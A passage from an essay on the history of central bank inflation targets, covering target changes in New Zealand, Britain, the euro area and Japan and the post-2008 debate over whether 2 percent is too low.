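McDermott and Williams report that long-run expectations rose after the change, but not by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence either way, because the survey data begin only in early 1996, less than a year before the change.

### New Zealand, 2002: a resignation and a new midpoint

In late April 2002 Don Brash resigned as governor, with immediate effect, to stand for Parliament for the opposition National Party. The fullest account of what followed is *Raising the inflation target….in 2002*, a later post by Michael Reddell on his blog, Croaking Cassandra. Reddell was one of the governor's three direct reports at the time of these events.

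The prime minister, Helen Clark, was furious, and Reddell had the impression that ministers did not want a "Brash clone" to succeed him. They had been uneasy about the Bank for years. New Zealand's incomes were not catching up with those of other rich countries, and its interest rates were usually no lower than Australia's even though its inflation target was lower. Cullen, by now finance minister, had long wondered whether the target was too restrictive.

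Ministers also had an immediate reason to review the midpoint. The acting governor, Rod Carr, raised the policy rate at his first two decisions, and the Bank's May forecasts were based on another 1.5 percentage points of increases over the next year or so, to bring inflation back to around 1.5 percent. Inflation had averaged about 2 percent over the previous ten years, and underlying inflation had never been in the bottom third of the band. Ministers could reasonably question whether borrowers should pay higher interest rates to return inflation to a midpoint where it had never stayed for long.

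Most of the expert advice was to keep the number unchanged. The government had commissioned a review from Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist and an authority on inflation targeting. His *Independent Review of the Operation of Monetary Policy in New Zealand* (2001) recommended keeping 1.5 percent and writing it into the agreement as a point target. It also warned that frequent changes to the agreement could disrupt the economy. The Bank's staff then prepared papers for the next governor, who for the first time might be an outsider with little background in monetary policy. The staff did not recommend a change either. By Reddell's account, they were not doctrinaire about the existing range but saw little prospect of real economic gain from raising it.

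As part of this work, Brook, Karagedikli and Scrimgeour's *An optimal inflation target for New Zealand* reviewed research on the best rate of inflation. It found that growth seemed to be independent of inflation at very low rates, including the whole range of 0 to 3 percent, but that higher inflation did significant damage. Some theorists warned against including zero in a target because of the risk of deflation. There was little data to test this, but the reviewers thought New Zealand was unlikely to be caught in a deflationary trap. They concluded that the country's average inflation had already been within the "optimal inflation range".

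The review therefore gave no reason to prefer either 1.5 or 2 percent over the other, so the choice had to depend on the drawbacks of keeping or raising the target. Keeping it meant higher interest rates for a while to bring inflation down by half a point, with no expected benefit to growth, while raising it risked persuading people that the target would rise again whenever it became inconvenient.

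The Treasury weighed these costs differently from the Bank's staff. In *Treasury Advice On RBNZ Policy Targets Agreement* (2002), its officials agreed that there was no strong evidence that any particular rate between 1 and 3 percent produced better long-term performance. They still preferred an explicit average of about 2 percent, because medium-term inflation expectations were already around that level and the Bank would not have to slow the economy to lower them. An average of 2 percent would also match other countries' targets and so be less likely to look "too low". The officials listed Canada, Israel and Sweden as aiming at 2 percent, and Australia, Britain, Iceland and Norway at 2.5. By 2002, then, New Zealand's officials were citing foreign targets to support 2 percent, the reverse of the popular story that other countries copied New Zealand. They acknowledged that a higher midpoint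 might raise expectations, particularly if people thought that more increases would follow.

At that stage Cullen wanted to keep the range of 0 to 3 percent while making clear that the Bank could use all of it. Clark preferred Australia's target, which had a midpoint of 2.5 percent. The new governor, Alan Bollard, had headed the Treasury when it gave its advice. He resisted Clark's preference, and his staff advised that 2.5 percent was not really consistent with the Bank's legal duty to maintain stable prices. On 17 September he and Cullen agreed on 1 to 3 percent "on average over the medium term", in the words of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *New Reserve Bank Policy Targets Agreement*. They did not mention 2 percent, the midpoint of the new range.

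Reddell attributes the change to "politics rather than solid economic analysis". That fairly explains why it happened in 2002, but the Treasury did make an economic case for 2 percent, and the Bank's own literature review had found nothing against it.

### Whether expectations moved

Opponents of the change mostly worried about inflation expectations. A week before the signing, Brash predicted that expectations and interest rates would rise. Business NZ, a business group, raised the same concern in *Inflation the test of Reserve Bank agreement*. It accepted that the amendment might not look significant but said it would be damaging if people came to expect more inflation.

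People who worked at the Reserve Bank disagree about how quickly inflation expectations responded when the target changed. Reddell recalls "no immediate increase in survey measures" of expectations. Lewis and McDermott (2016), in *New Zealand's experience with changing its inflation target*, found that numerical changes in the target altered long-run expectations immediately.

Their estimate comes from a curve fitted to many surveys at once. Lewis (2016), in *Inflation expectations curve*, describes the method, which uses twelve surveys that ask about inflation between one and ten years ahead. At each date, expected inflation τ years ahead is

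expected inflation = L + S·e^(−φτ) + B·φτ·e^(−φτ)

where L, S and B are numbers chosen to fit that date's surveys and φ sets how quickly temporary influences fade. A jump in oil prices, for example, changes S and B and so raises expectations for the next year or two. As τ grows, the last two terms shrink toward zero and only L remains. L is therefore an estimate of the inflation rate that respondents think the Bank is really aiming for. Its averages under the three agreements were:

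| Period | Target band | Midpoint | Long-run expected inflation | Excess over the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2002 | 0 to 3 percent | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 2002 to 2012 | 1 to 3 percent | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2012 to early 2016 | 1 to 3 percent, with a focus on 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Long-run expectations were clearly higher in the decade after 2002, by slightly more than the half-point increase in the target midpoint. But ten-year averages do not show when or why they rose. People may have been responding to inflation itself, which averaged 2.79 percent from 2002 to 2011 (Lewis, McDermott and Richardson, 2016, *Inflation expectations and the conduct of monetary policy in New Zealand*).

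The two accounts may also refer to different respondents. Professional forecasters, who supply most of the long-range figures, tend to expect inflation to return to the official target. Businesses pay more attention to recent inflation, so a new agreement would not change their answers immediately. If Reddell was thinking of the broader surveys of expectations for the next year or two, he and the statisticians could both be right. On long-run expectations, the systematic estimate deserves more weight than a recollection from fourteen years later.

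Neither account shows expectations becoming unanchored. Long-run expectations stayed inside the band throughout, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that the Bank had been able to make small changes to the target without risking this.

### Core inflation above 3 percent

Reddell thinks the lack of an immediate response gave Bollard a modest "free lunch". As in Barro and Gordon's model, the Bank could let the economy run a little faster as long as firms and unions kept planning for the old rate. Reddell suspects they did so because the part of the band between 0 and 1 percent had long had no practical effect, so removing it seemed to change nothing.

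The benefit did not last. Soon after taking office, Bollard cut the policy rate by 0.75 percentage points. The Bank later had to raise the rate by more than it had cut it, but was slow to do so, and core inflation rose above 3 percent over the next few years. Reddell blames the cuts, which Bollard acknowledged at the end of his term had been unnecessary. Reddell gives the new agreement a smaller role, saying the mistake would have been "a little harder" to make without it.

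It is hard to measure how much the 2002 agreement contributed to the higher inflation. The ceiling was 3 percent before and after 2002, so core inflation above 3 percent was above target under either version. McDermott and Williams say the Bank was slow to recognize how strongly demand and the housing market were pushing prices up, an error it could also have made with a midpoint of 1.5 percent. The average of 2.79 percent includes the effect of an increase in GST from 12.5 to 15 percent in October 2010, but this added at most about 0.2 points a year to the ten-year average. Without it, inflation was still more than half a point above the new midpoint. The higher midpoint and the looser policy came from the same dissatisfaction with the Bank, so it is hard to treat one as the cause of the other.

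### New Zealand, 2012: the midpoint gets a mention

In most years since 1990, inflation expectations had been close to the top of the band. In September 2012 a new Policy Targets Agreement kept the band at 1 to 3 percent but required the Bank to focus on keeping average inflation near the 2 percent midpoint, in order to bring expectations down to 2 percent. The timing again followed from a change of governor, this time a routine one.

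Expectations did fall, from about 2.5 percent in 2011 to around 2 percent by early 2016. But inflation fell too, averaging 0.93 percent from 2012 to early 2016. It was below the midpoint throughout and below the bottom of the band from the last quarter of 2014, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2016). It is therefore impossible to say how much the new wording lowered expectations. The stronger evidence for the target is that people still expected inflation of about 2 percent in the long run after it had averaged less than half that for years.

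Lewis and colleagues warn that by 2016 the public was giving more weight to past inflation, and less to the target, than it used to. They thought this could make re-anchoring expectations more costly than before, so the easy adjustments of the past may not be a good guide to later ones.

A comparison with Australia suggests that other influences on inflation can outweigh a half-point difference in the target. Australia had the 2.5 percent midpoint that Clark had wanted. In the ten years to March 2024, consumer prices rose by 30.3 percent in New Zealand and 30.4 percent in Australia, according to Croaking Cassandra's *Two central banks*. If both countries had hit their midpoints exactly, prices would have risen by 22 percent in New Zealand and 28 percent in Australia. Australian prices had been rising faster until just before the pandemic, as the targets would imply, but the inflation that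 followed erased the difference.

### Britain: a lower number on a different index

In December 2003 Britain's finance minister, Gordon Brown, changed the Bank of England's inflation target from 2.5 percent to 2, but he also changed the price index, so the two figures are not directly comparable. He replaced the index of retail prices without mortgage interest with the consumer price index, the British version of the harmonised index used in the euro area. He had announced the plan in June, in a statement on whether Britain should join the euro.

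The old index usually showed half a point to a full point more inflation than the new one, partly because it included more of the costs of owning a home and partly because it averaged some price changes differently. If one shop doubles the price of a shirt and another halves it, the ratios of new to old prices are 2 and 0.5. For some goods the retail index used a simple average of such ratios, here 1.25, or a 25 percent rise. The consumer index mostly uses the geometric average, the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1, or no change.

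A target of 2 percent on the new index was therefore equivalent to about 2.5 to 3 percent on the old one. Brown lowered the number but left the goal itself unchanged or slightly higher. The Federal Reserve's move from a consumer price index to the PCE index had a similar effect. Nothing suggests that British expectations became unanchored, but the switch was hardly a test of them because it was meant to leave policy roughly unchanged. The Bank of England surveyed the public about prices in the shops without naming an index, so most respondents had no reason to answer differently.

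### The euro area: from "below 2" to 2

When the European Central Bank's Governing Council reviewed its strategy in 2003, it kept its definition of price stability as inflation below 2 percent but added that it would aim for a rate "below, but close to, 2%". The Bundesbank's 2021 article *The Eurosystem's monetary policy strategy* gives the reasons. Besides the familiar concerns about deflation and measurement bias, the Council had to consider differences in inflation between member countries. If inflation averages 1 percent across the euro area, a country 1.5 points below the average has falling prices.

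This was a large change on paper, since the original definition had allowed anything from 0 to 2 percent, but expectations hardly moved. Professional forecasters in the ECB's own survey expected inflation of about 1.9 percent five years ahead both before and after the change, so the Council had mostly stated what they already believed.

Under the new wording, inflation of 2.3 percent missed the aim and fell outside the definition of price stability, while inflation of 1.2 percent only missed the aim. The Bundesbank thinks this difference may have led people to expect the ECB to respond less vigorously to low inflation than to high, and that this may have lowered inflation expectations in the 2010s. In a 2025 speech, *Target achieved, but challenges still remain*, Bundesbank president Nagel says the wording left room for "interpretation (and misinterpretation)".

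In July 2021, after a review lasting a year and a half, the Council replaced the formula with a target of 2 percent and said it considered inflation above and below the target equally undesirable. Ending the asymmetry was the bigger change, since the number rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 points for anyone who had read "close to 2" as 1.8 or 1.9.

Long-run inflation forecasts in the ECB's survey rose from about 1.7 percent in early 2021 to about 2 percent a year later, as the Council wanted. But euro area inflation had reached 5 percent by the end of 2021, and that alone could have raised the forecasts. The Council confirmed the target in 2025.

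### Japan: a target well above experience

Japan made the boldest change. Its prices had been flat or falling for most of the time since the late 1990s, so the new target was far from what people were used to. In February 2012, three weeks after the Federal Reserve's announcement, the Bank of Japan adopted a goal of 1 percent "for the time being", within a range of up to 2 percent that it considered consistent with price stability.

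Shinzo Abe, the leader of the opposition, made a 2 percent target part of his campaign for the December 2012 election and won. On 22 January 2013 the Bank of Japan adopted a 2 percent target and issued a joint statement with his government. Two of the nine policy board members voted against the 2 percent figure. That April a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, promised to reach 2 percent in about two years and began buying government bonds in very large amounts.

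Inflation expectations in Japan rose in 2013, but most measures stayed below 2 percent. Consumer price inflation, excluding fresh food and the effect of a sales tax increase, reached about 1.5 percent in the spring of 2014 and fell back to near zero a year later. Expectations then drifted down as well. In a September 2016 policy review, the Bank of Japan blamed falling oil prices, weak demand after the tax increase and slower growth in emerging economies. It also concluded that people based their expectations largely on past inflation. Inflation did not settle above 2 percent until 2022, when import prices were rising around the world.

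Japan's experience shows that announcing a new target is not enough to raise expectations to it, even with heavy bond purchases. Expectations did not rise above 2 percent, so the episode doesn't show that raising a target is dangerous. The consequence for the Bank of Japan was that it spent nearly a decade missing a target it had promised to reach in two years.

### Why these changes do not test a move away from 2

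Most of the changes were small, and all of them either brought the target closer to 2 percent or made 2 percent more explicit:

| Change | Effect on the rate aimed at | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1996 | Midpoint up from 1 to 1.5 | A coalition deal |
| New Zealand, 2002 | Midpoint up from 1.5 to 2 | The governor's resignation |
| Euro area, 2003 | From anywhere below 2 to just below 2 | A strategy review |
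| Britain, 2003 | Number down from 2.5 to 2; little changed or slightly higher on the old index | The government's decision on the euro |
| New Zealand, 2012 | None; the agreement names the midpoint | A new governor |
| Japan, 2013 | Up from 1 to 2 | An election |
| Euro area, 2021 | Up from just below 2 to 2 | A strategy review |

In 2007, the Czech central bank announced that it would lower its inflation target from 3 percent to 2 percent.

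These cases show that a central bank can change its target without losing credibility. New Zealand raised its midpoint twice in six years, and long-run expectations remained within the band. But its 2002 change was easy partly because inflation and medium-term expectations were already around 2 percent. The ECB was in a similar position in 2003. A government that raised its target to 3 or 4 percent while people expected 2 would have to persuade them to expect higher inflation. Japan tried for years to raise expectations to 2 percent and failed.

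A government moving its target toward 2 percent could also defend the change by citing other countries. New Zealand's Treasury could point to Canada and Sweden to show anyone who suspected the government of going soft on inflation that it was copying respectable countries. The first country to leave 2 percent would have no such examples. People might reasonably wonder whether a government willing to raise its target from 2 to 3 percent would later raise it to 4, as New Zealand's Treasury feared they might in 2002. After that year's change, long-run inflation expectations did rise from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points above the target midpoint, although high inflation may explain the increase.

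A larger change in the target also causes larger losses for people with fixed contracts. A lender due $100 in ten years who expected 1.5 percent inflation loses about 5 percent of the payment's purchasing power if inflation is 2 percent instead. A lender who expected 2 percent and gets 4 percent loses about 18 percent. New Zealand's lenders could accept the smaller loss without much protest, and many had probably priced it in by 2002, since forecasters had been expecting about 2 percent for years.

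## 2008 to 2020: the argument that 2 percent is too low

In December 2008 the Federal Reserve ran out of room to cut interest rates. Over sixteen months it had lowered its policy rate from 5.25 percent to between 0 and 0.25 percent, and unemployment was still rising. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent in 2009 and was still 7.6 percent in April 2013. Many other central banks had cut their rates to 1 percent or less. Some economists blamed the 2 percent inflation target, because it keeps interest rates low in normal times and leaves a central bank little room to cut them in a bad recession.

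### How the target limits interest-rate cuts

Over the long run, a central bank's policy rate tends toward the sum of two numbers:

normal policy rate = neutral real rate + inflation target

The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. It depends on how much people want to save and how much firms want to invest, which a central bank does not control. The target is a choice. In a recession the bank cuts its policy rate below normal, but it has to stop near zero. Suppose that a recession calls for a cut of 5 percentage points:

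| Neutral real rate (percent) | Inflation target (percent) | Normal policy rate (percent) | Part of the cut that is impossible (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

When the neutral real rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the shortfall under a 2 percent inflation target grows from 1 percentage point to 2.5. A 4 percent target would reduce it to half a point.

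The neutral real rate did fall. *The Optimal Inflation Target and the Natural Rate of Interest* (Andrade, Galí and colleagues, 2019) puts the American rate before the crisis at 2.5 percent, and by 2016 common estimates were 1 percent or lower. Proposed explanations for the decline include slower productivity growth, ageing populations and a stronger preference for safe assets. Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, and his co-authors worked out what this meant for central banks in *What Else Can Central Banks Do?*, a 2016 Naked Capitalism column. They estimated that with a normal policy rate of 3 percent, the lower bound would limit rate cuts whenever unemployment rose 1.1 points above its natural rate. Six of the seven American recessions of the previous fifty years had been worse than that.

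A cut of 5 points is large but not rare. Equitable Growth's *On the Proper Inflation Target* (2014) lists thirteen episodes since 1954 in which the Federal Reserve cut rates, with a median cut of 4.3 points. Starting from a normal rate of 4 percent, the Fed could have made six of the thirteen cuts in full, compared with four from 2.5 percent and eight from 4.5 percent. However, the list probably overstates how much room the Fed needs to cut rates. The cuts of 8.5 and 9 points came when inflation was high, and rates fell partly because inflation did. The largest cut, 9.5 points, includes a drop to minus 4.5 percent in 2009 that a policy rule prescribed but the Fed could not make.

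Central banks knew about the lower bound on interest rates when they chose their targets, but most thought it hardly mattered. New Zealand officials at times put this assumption in writing, according to Michael Reddell's post *Preparing for the next serious recession* (2018) on the blog Croaking Cassandra. Japan's interest rates had already been stuck near zero for years, but many economists blamed mistakes by the Bank of Japan.

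Brad DeLong, a Berkeley economist, recalled in Equitable Growth's *My Sections* that as early as the summer of 1992, he and Lawrence Summers had warned a Federal Reserve conference against lowering the Fed's informal inflation goal from 5 percent to 2. The Fed had just cut rates by about 6 points in response to what DeLong considered a small shock, and they thought a large one would require bigger cuts.

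### The proposals for 3 or 4 percent

The first estimates of the output lost to the zero lower bound were large. In *Heeding Daedalus*, Williams (2009) simulated the American economy with interest rates cut by a further 4 percentage points and concluded that the bound would cost the country $1.8 trillion in output over four years. In these simulations, the bound contributed little to the 2008 collapse but slowed the recovery.

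The proposal for 4 percent is usually traced to *Rethinking Macroeconomic Policy* (Blanchard, Dell'Ariccia and Mauro, 2010). The paper attracted considerable attention because Olivier Blanchard was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. A simple policy rule suggested that the Fed would have cut rates by another 3 to 5 percentage points if it could. With higher inflation beforehand, it could have cut further, and governments would have needed to borrow less. Blanchard and his co-authors asked whether the net costs of inflation were much higher "at, say, 4 percent than at 2 percent" and whether expectations would be harder to anchor there. They left both questions open and did not recommend 4 percent. They offered no calculation for the figure, a round number that made the question concrete and that later writers adopted.

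Ball recommended a 4 percent target in his 2013 column *The Case for 4% Inflation*. He estimated that if central banks had been aiming for 4 percent in the early 2000s, they could have cut interest rates by 2 more percentage points, which would have lowered average American unemployment from 2010 to 2013 by 2 percentage points. Frederic Mishkin had objected that a shock as large as the 2008 financial crisis came only once in seventy years. Ball answered that Japan's interest rates had reached the zero bound in 1997 after a separate financial crisis. Central banks had begun to aim for inflation of 2 percent or less only around 1990, and within twenty years interest rates had hit zero in the two largest economies that did so.

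Ball also examined the eight American recessions since 1960. Because the policy rate cannot go below zero, the real rate cannot go below minus the rate of inflation. A recession that starts with 2 percent inflation usually lowers inflation to about 1 percent, so the real rate can fall only to about minus 1 percent. Three of the eight recessions started with inflation between 2 and 3 percent. The zero bound severely constrained policy in the worst of these, in 2008 and 2009, while the policy rate fell to 1.2 and 1.0 percent in the two mild ones. The other five started with inflation above 4 percent, so Ball checked how low the real rate had gone. It fell below minus 4 percent in two of them and to minus 2.3 percent in a third, all lower than a floor of minus 1 percent would have allowed. It reached minus 0.6 percent in the recession of 1990 and 1991, just above that floor, and stayed above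 zero in the recession of 1981 and 1982.

Ball's historical evidence supports his claim that the lower bound on interest rates would bind in a large fraction of recessions, but less strongly than his count implies. He used the real rates that the Fed allowed, which were not necessarily the rates the economy needed. In the 1970s, the Fed kept policy too loose and inflation rose into double digits. A real rate of minus 4 percent in that decade may have been a mistake, and a bound that prevented it might have helped the economy.

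The idea spread to other well-known economists. Paul Krugman called for a 4 percent target at the European Central Bank's forum in Portugal in 2014, and Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard published a critique soon afterwards, according to Central Banking's *Rogoff and Ball cross swords over 4% inflation target*. On 8 June 2017, twenty-two economists, among them Ball, DeLong, Joseph Stiglitz and the former Minneapolis Fed president Narayana Kocherlakota, wrote to the Federal Reserve. Their letter, reproduced in the Center for Popular Democracy's *Prominent Economists Question Fed Inflation Target* (2017), became known by the slogan "Rethink 2%". The economists argued that even if 2 percent had been right ten years earlier, the right target was now higher because the neutral real rate had fallen. They did not propose a number, but asked the Fed to appoint a commission to study the question. They also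 asked it to make clear that 2 percent was a target and not a ceiling, because some policymakers seemed to be treating it as a ceiling.

Janet Yellen, who had pressed Greenspan for a number in 1996, now chaired the Fed. Six days after the letter, she called the choice of target one of the Fed's most important decisions and said "it is one we will be reconsidering at some future time", according to Central Banking's *Yellen willing to reassess 2% target*. Money and Banking had been reluctant to endorse a change, but its 2017 commentary *The case for a higher inflation target gets stronger* accepted that several lines of research had strengthened the case for about 3 percent. The main remaining concern was the cost of moving to a higher target.

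The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, added in a white paper that higher inflation helps households climb out of debt. This argument is weaker because it applies only to debts that people took on before they expected the higher inflation. Once everyone expects 4 percent inflation, lenders charge 2 percentage points more interest on new loans, which cancels the benefit to borrowers.

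### What it costs to live with 4 percent

None of these proposals makes sense if 4 percent inflation does serious harm year after year. Economists who model the best inflation rate mostly focus on one kind of harm, which arises because firms change their prices at different times.

Two identical firms might each reset their prices once a year, one in January and the other in July. With 4 percent inflation, the firm that has just raised its price charges about 2 percent more than the other, and six months later the positions are reversed. Customers keep switching to the cheaper firm, so one firm works overtime while the other has idle staff, even though both are equally efficient. With 2 percent inflation, the price gap is only 1 percent. The waste from this switching grows roughly with the square of the gap, so doubling inflation about quadruples it.

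How much this matters depends on how firms decide when to change a price. These models usually make the simplest assumption, that each firm has the same chance of changing its price in any period, however long it has waited. Some firms are then stuck with very old prices, and the waste is large. If firms can instead change a price once it is far enough out of line, the largest gaps never develop. Emi Nakamura and colleagues tested this by comparing the late 1970s with recent years. Under the usual assumption, high inflation should have produced a much wider spread in the size of price changes, but the spread was about the same in both periods. Andrade and colleagues reply that the two assumptions differ less at 2 to 4 percent inflation than at 10, and that shops make many small price changes that a firm waiting for a large gap would not make.

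A second cost of higher inflation, which Feldstein stressed in 1996, comes from taxes on nominal interest. For a saver who earns a real return of 2 percent and pays tax at 25 percent, a rise in inflation from 2 to 4 percent increases the tax from half of the real return to three-quarters. If the real return is only 0.5 percent, the tax exceeds the entire real return even at 2 percent inflation. So the fall in real interest rates that strengthens the case for a higher target also makes this distortion worse for savers. Blanchard and colleagues pointed out that governments could remove the distortion by taxing only real returns, but a central bank can't change the tax code, so it has to choose a target for the existing tax system.

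Some costs of higher inflation are harder to model. In *Is 2 percent a good target rate for inflation?* (Ben-Achour, 2017), former Fed official Donald Kohn said that higher inflation makes prices harder for businesses and individuals to understand, though he also thought the 2 percent target deserved another look. Blanchard and colleagues worried most that people would respond to higher inflation by linking wages to prices, as New Zealanders had in the early 1980s. A jump in the oil price would then raise wages directly. The Bundesbank added that the public simply dislikes inflation, and that analyses that ignore this understate the cost.

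Ball thought 4 percent inflation would do minimal harm. He quoted Krugman's remark that efforts to measure the harm done by inflation "come up with embarrassingly small numbers". Blanchard and colleagues agreed that the effects on output are hard to detect while inflation stays in single digits. But harm too small to detect in the data may still outweigh the benefit of a higher target if the harm occurs every year and the benefit only occasionally.

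### Why models disagree about the best rate

Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Wieland (2011) focus on that comparison in *The Optimal Inflation Rate in New Keynesian Models*. New Keynesian models, the standard tool of central bank research, describe an economy in which firms change prices only occasionally, so interest rates affect output as well as inflation. Coibion and colleagues added the lower bound to such a model, set it to match American history, and found that households in the model were best off with inflation of 1.5 percent.

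They got this low figure even though their model treats the zero bound as harmful. In the model, two years at zero interest rates do as much harm as a permanent 6.2 percent cut in consumption, significantly more than Williams had estimated for the actual recession. But such an episode happens only about once in twenty years, so the loss spread over those 80 quarters is about 0.08 percent of consumption. Even if a higher target eliminated the problem, the country could gain no more than that, and the extra inflation would do harm in every quarter.

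Coibion and colleagues then changed their assumptions one at a time to see what would raise the best rate:

- Allowing for uncertainty about the economy raised it to 1.9 percent.
- If every firm changed its price after exactly three quarters, so that no price became very old, it was 2.2 percent.
- Making swings in output more than ten times as important as swings in inflation still left it below 2.5 percent.
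- Making the bound bind three times as often, so that the economy spent 15 percent of the time there at 3 percent inflation, raised it to 3 percent.

They also tested the claim that employers rarely cut pay, which Akerlof, Dickens and Perry had used to argue for some inflation. In their model, this reluctance to cut pay lowered the best inflation rate. If wages do not fall in a slump, firms' costs and prices fall less, which makes a slide into deflation less likely. The same fact about wages can therefore support a higher or a lower target, depending on whether the danger is layoffs at individual firms or deflation across the economy.

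In 2010, Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe put the best inflation rate lower still, slightly below zero. They drew on Milton Friedman's argument that inflation makes people waste effort on keeping little cash, because cash pays no interest. This waste disappears only when prices fall fast enough for cash to earn the same real return as a bond. Sticky prices, however, favor zero inflation, because then no firm's price goes out of date. The best compromise is mild deflation. The lower bound hardly affects their result because, as Coibion and colleagues point out, the economy in their model has practically no chance of reaching it.

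Andrade and colleagues asked instead how the best target changes when the neutral real rate does. They estimated a model of the American economy on pre-crisis data, with sticky wages as well as sticky prices, and ran long simulations at different inflation targets. With a neutral real rate of 2.5 percent, the best target was about 2 percent, and interest rates hit zero about 6 percent of the time. When they lowered the neutral rate by 1 percentage point and left the target unchanged, the risk of hitting zero almost doubled. The best response was to raise the target by 0.99 percentage points, which limited the increase in that risk to half a percentage point. The results were similar whether the neutral rate fell because of productivity, population or demand for safe assets.

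A central bank doesn't know the neutral rate, or much else in the model, with any precision. When Andrade and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty, the best target rose to 2.4 percent, because a target too low does more damage than one too high by the same amount. A 1-point fall in the neutral rate then raised the best target by about 0.9 points.

The decimals in their estimates also deserve little weight, because they depend on a technical choice. Estimating a model of this kind gives a range of plausible values for each of its features, and an economist can summarize the range by its mean, median or most likely value. In slides for an earlier version of the paper, Andrade, Galí and colleagues (2018) reported the best target under each choice. For the United States, it was 2.21 percent using the mean, 2.12 using the median and 1.85 using the most likely value, so the choice alone can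 move the answer from above 2 percent to below it. For the euro area, the corresponding figures were 1.58, 1.49 and 1.31 percent.

Most of the disagreement comes from two assumptions, how often the economy reaches the lower bound and how much harm inflation does in ordinary years:

| Source | How often the lower bound binds | Costs of inflation | Best rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe | Practically never | Sticky prices, cash that earns nothing | Slightly below 0 |
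| Coibion and colleagues, main case | About 5 percent of the time at 3 percent inflation | Sticky prices, less stable inflation | 1.5 |
| Coibion and colleagues, bound binds three times as often | 15 percent of the time at 3 percent inflation | The same | 3 |
| Andrade and colleagues, neutral real rate of 2.5 percent | About 6 percent of the time | Sticky prices and wages | About 2 |
| Andrade and colleagues, neutral real rate of 1.5 percent | About 6.5 percent of the time at the new target | The same | About 3 |
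| Ball | In a large fraction of recessions | Minimal | 4 |

Other models that Andrade and colleagues survey fit this pattern. If firms choose when to change their prices, the best inflation rate is negative without a lower bound on interest rates and positive with one. Klaus Adam and Henning Weber obtained a positive rate without the bound, from a model in which firms' productivity changes at different speeds. Products tend to become cheaper to make as firms learn, and positive inflation makes older products cheaper relative to new ones without firms having to reprice them.

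### The Bundesbank's objection

The proposals assume that a recession would call for the same cut in interest rates whatever the target. The Bundesbank disputed this in *Lower bound, inflation target and the anchoring of inflation expectations* (June 2018). A firm that sets a price it will keep for some time considers demand for its product and how far inflation will erode the price. With a higher target, erosion matters more, so the firm makes larger price changes to protect itself and pays less attention to demand.

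Inflation across the economy then responds less to demand. To push inflation back up in a slump, the central bank has to raise demand by more than before, which requires larger interest rate cuts. If, for illustration, a 4 percent target added 2 points of room to cut rates but recessions came to require cuts that were 1 point larger, the net gain would be only 1 point. The wider gaps between firms' prices would remain a drawback.

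A short summary on the Bundesbank's website overstated the problem by claiming that the extra room would be "lost as quickly as it is gained". The full article describes this only as a possibility and concludes that the central bank loses part of the room.

The effect also depends on the usual assumption that a firm's chance of changing its price is the same at any inflation rate. If firms changed their prices more often when inflation was higher, prices would respond faster to demand, which would offset some or all of the loss. Coibion and colleagues allowed for more frequent changes and still found that the best inflation rate was below 2 percent. Dropping the Bundesbank's assumption therefore weakens this argument against a 4 percent target but does not by itself justify one.

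### Other ways around the lower bound

A central bank has less need of a higher inflation target if it can still fight recessions when interest rates reach zero. One way to do this is to set rates below zero. Cash pays no interest, but storing and insuring large amounts of it costs money, so banks will accept slightly negative rates before they switch to it. Several central banks tried this and showed that the true lower bound is somewhat below zero. In the arithmetic above, a floor of minus 0.5 percent would give a central bank as much extra room to cut rates as raising the target by half a percentage point.

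Central banks also bought bonds in large quantities to push down long-term interest rates, and promised to keep short-term rates low. The Bundesbank's researchers left bond buying out of their model but cited it as a reason to worry less about the bound, although they considered it risky in the long run. DeLong was unconvinced that such tools were enough, and asked why employment had been so low for a decade if they were. Low employment doesn't settle the matter, since government budgets and damaged banks also held back the recovery. But Fed policymakers also remained concerned that bond purchases and promises about future rates worked less well than ordinary rate cuts, according to Gourio, Johannsen and López-Salido (2025) in *The Origins, Structure, and Results of the Federal Reserve’s 2019–20 Review*.

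In the models, price-level targeting is a more ambitious substitute for a higher inflation target. The central bank aims for a path of prices and makes up for past misses. Suppose the path rises by 2 percent a year and inflation is only 1 percent for two years. Prices are then about 2 percent too low, and the bank must allow inflation of about 3 percent for the next two years to catch up. If people understand this, they expect higher inflation during the slump, when that expectation helps. Coibion and colleagues found that even a modest version did more good than raising the target, and that the best inflation rate was then very low. In simulations by Andrade and colleagues, price-level targeting also lowered the best target and made it less sensitive to the neutral rate.

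These results assume that people believe the promise completely. The promise is hard to keep because of the same problem as in Barro and Gordon's model, but in reverse. During the slump, the bank wants people to expect 3 percent inflation later. Once the economy recovers, it would rather have 2 percent, and nothing forces it to deliver the extra point. A higher permanent target does not depend on such a promise, because the bank never has to overshoot it.

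### The Federal Reserve's review of 2019 and 2020

In November 2018 the Federal Reserve announced its first comprehensive public review of how it made policy. The fall in the neutral rate was a main reason for the review. Gourio and colleagues explain that until about 2014, policymakers regarded very low interest rates as a passing effect of the crisis. Their 2012 statement announcing the 2 percent target did not mention the lower bound on interest rates. By the end of the decade, they expected the bound to be a recurring problem.

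The signatories of the 2017 letter had said that this problem might require a higher target, but the Fed excluded that remedy from the start. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Monetary Policy Strategy, Tools, and Communications* took the 2 percent goal "as given", so it was not the reconsideration that Yellen had spoken of. In his speech *The Federal Reserve's Review of Its Monetary Policy Strategy*, Fed vice chair Richard Clarida (2019) said that the existing framework had served the Fed well. The first question he set out was whether to make up for past misses of the target.

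To study the questions that remained, the Fed held fourteen public meetings in 2019 with unions, small businesses, retirees, community colleges and groups representing poorer neighbourhoods, and another during the pandemic in 2020. It organized a research conference in Chicago. Its staff wrote a series of memos, and the policy committee discussed the results at five meetings in a row, beginning in July 2019.

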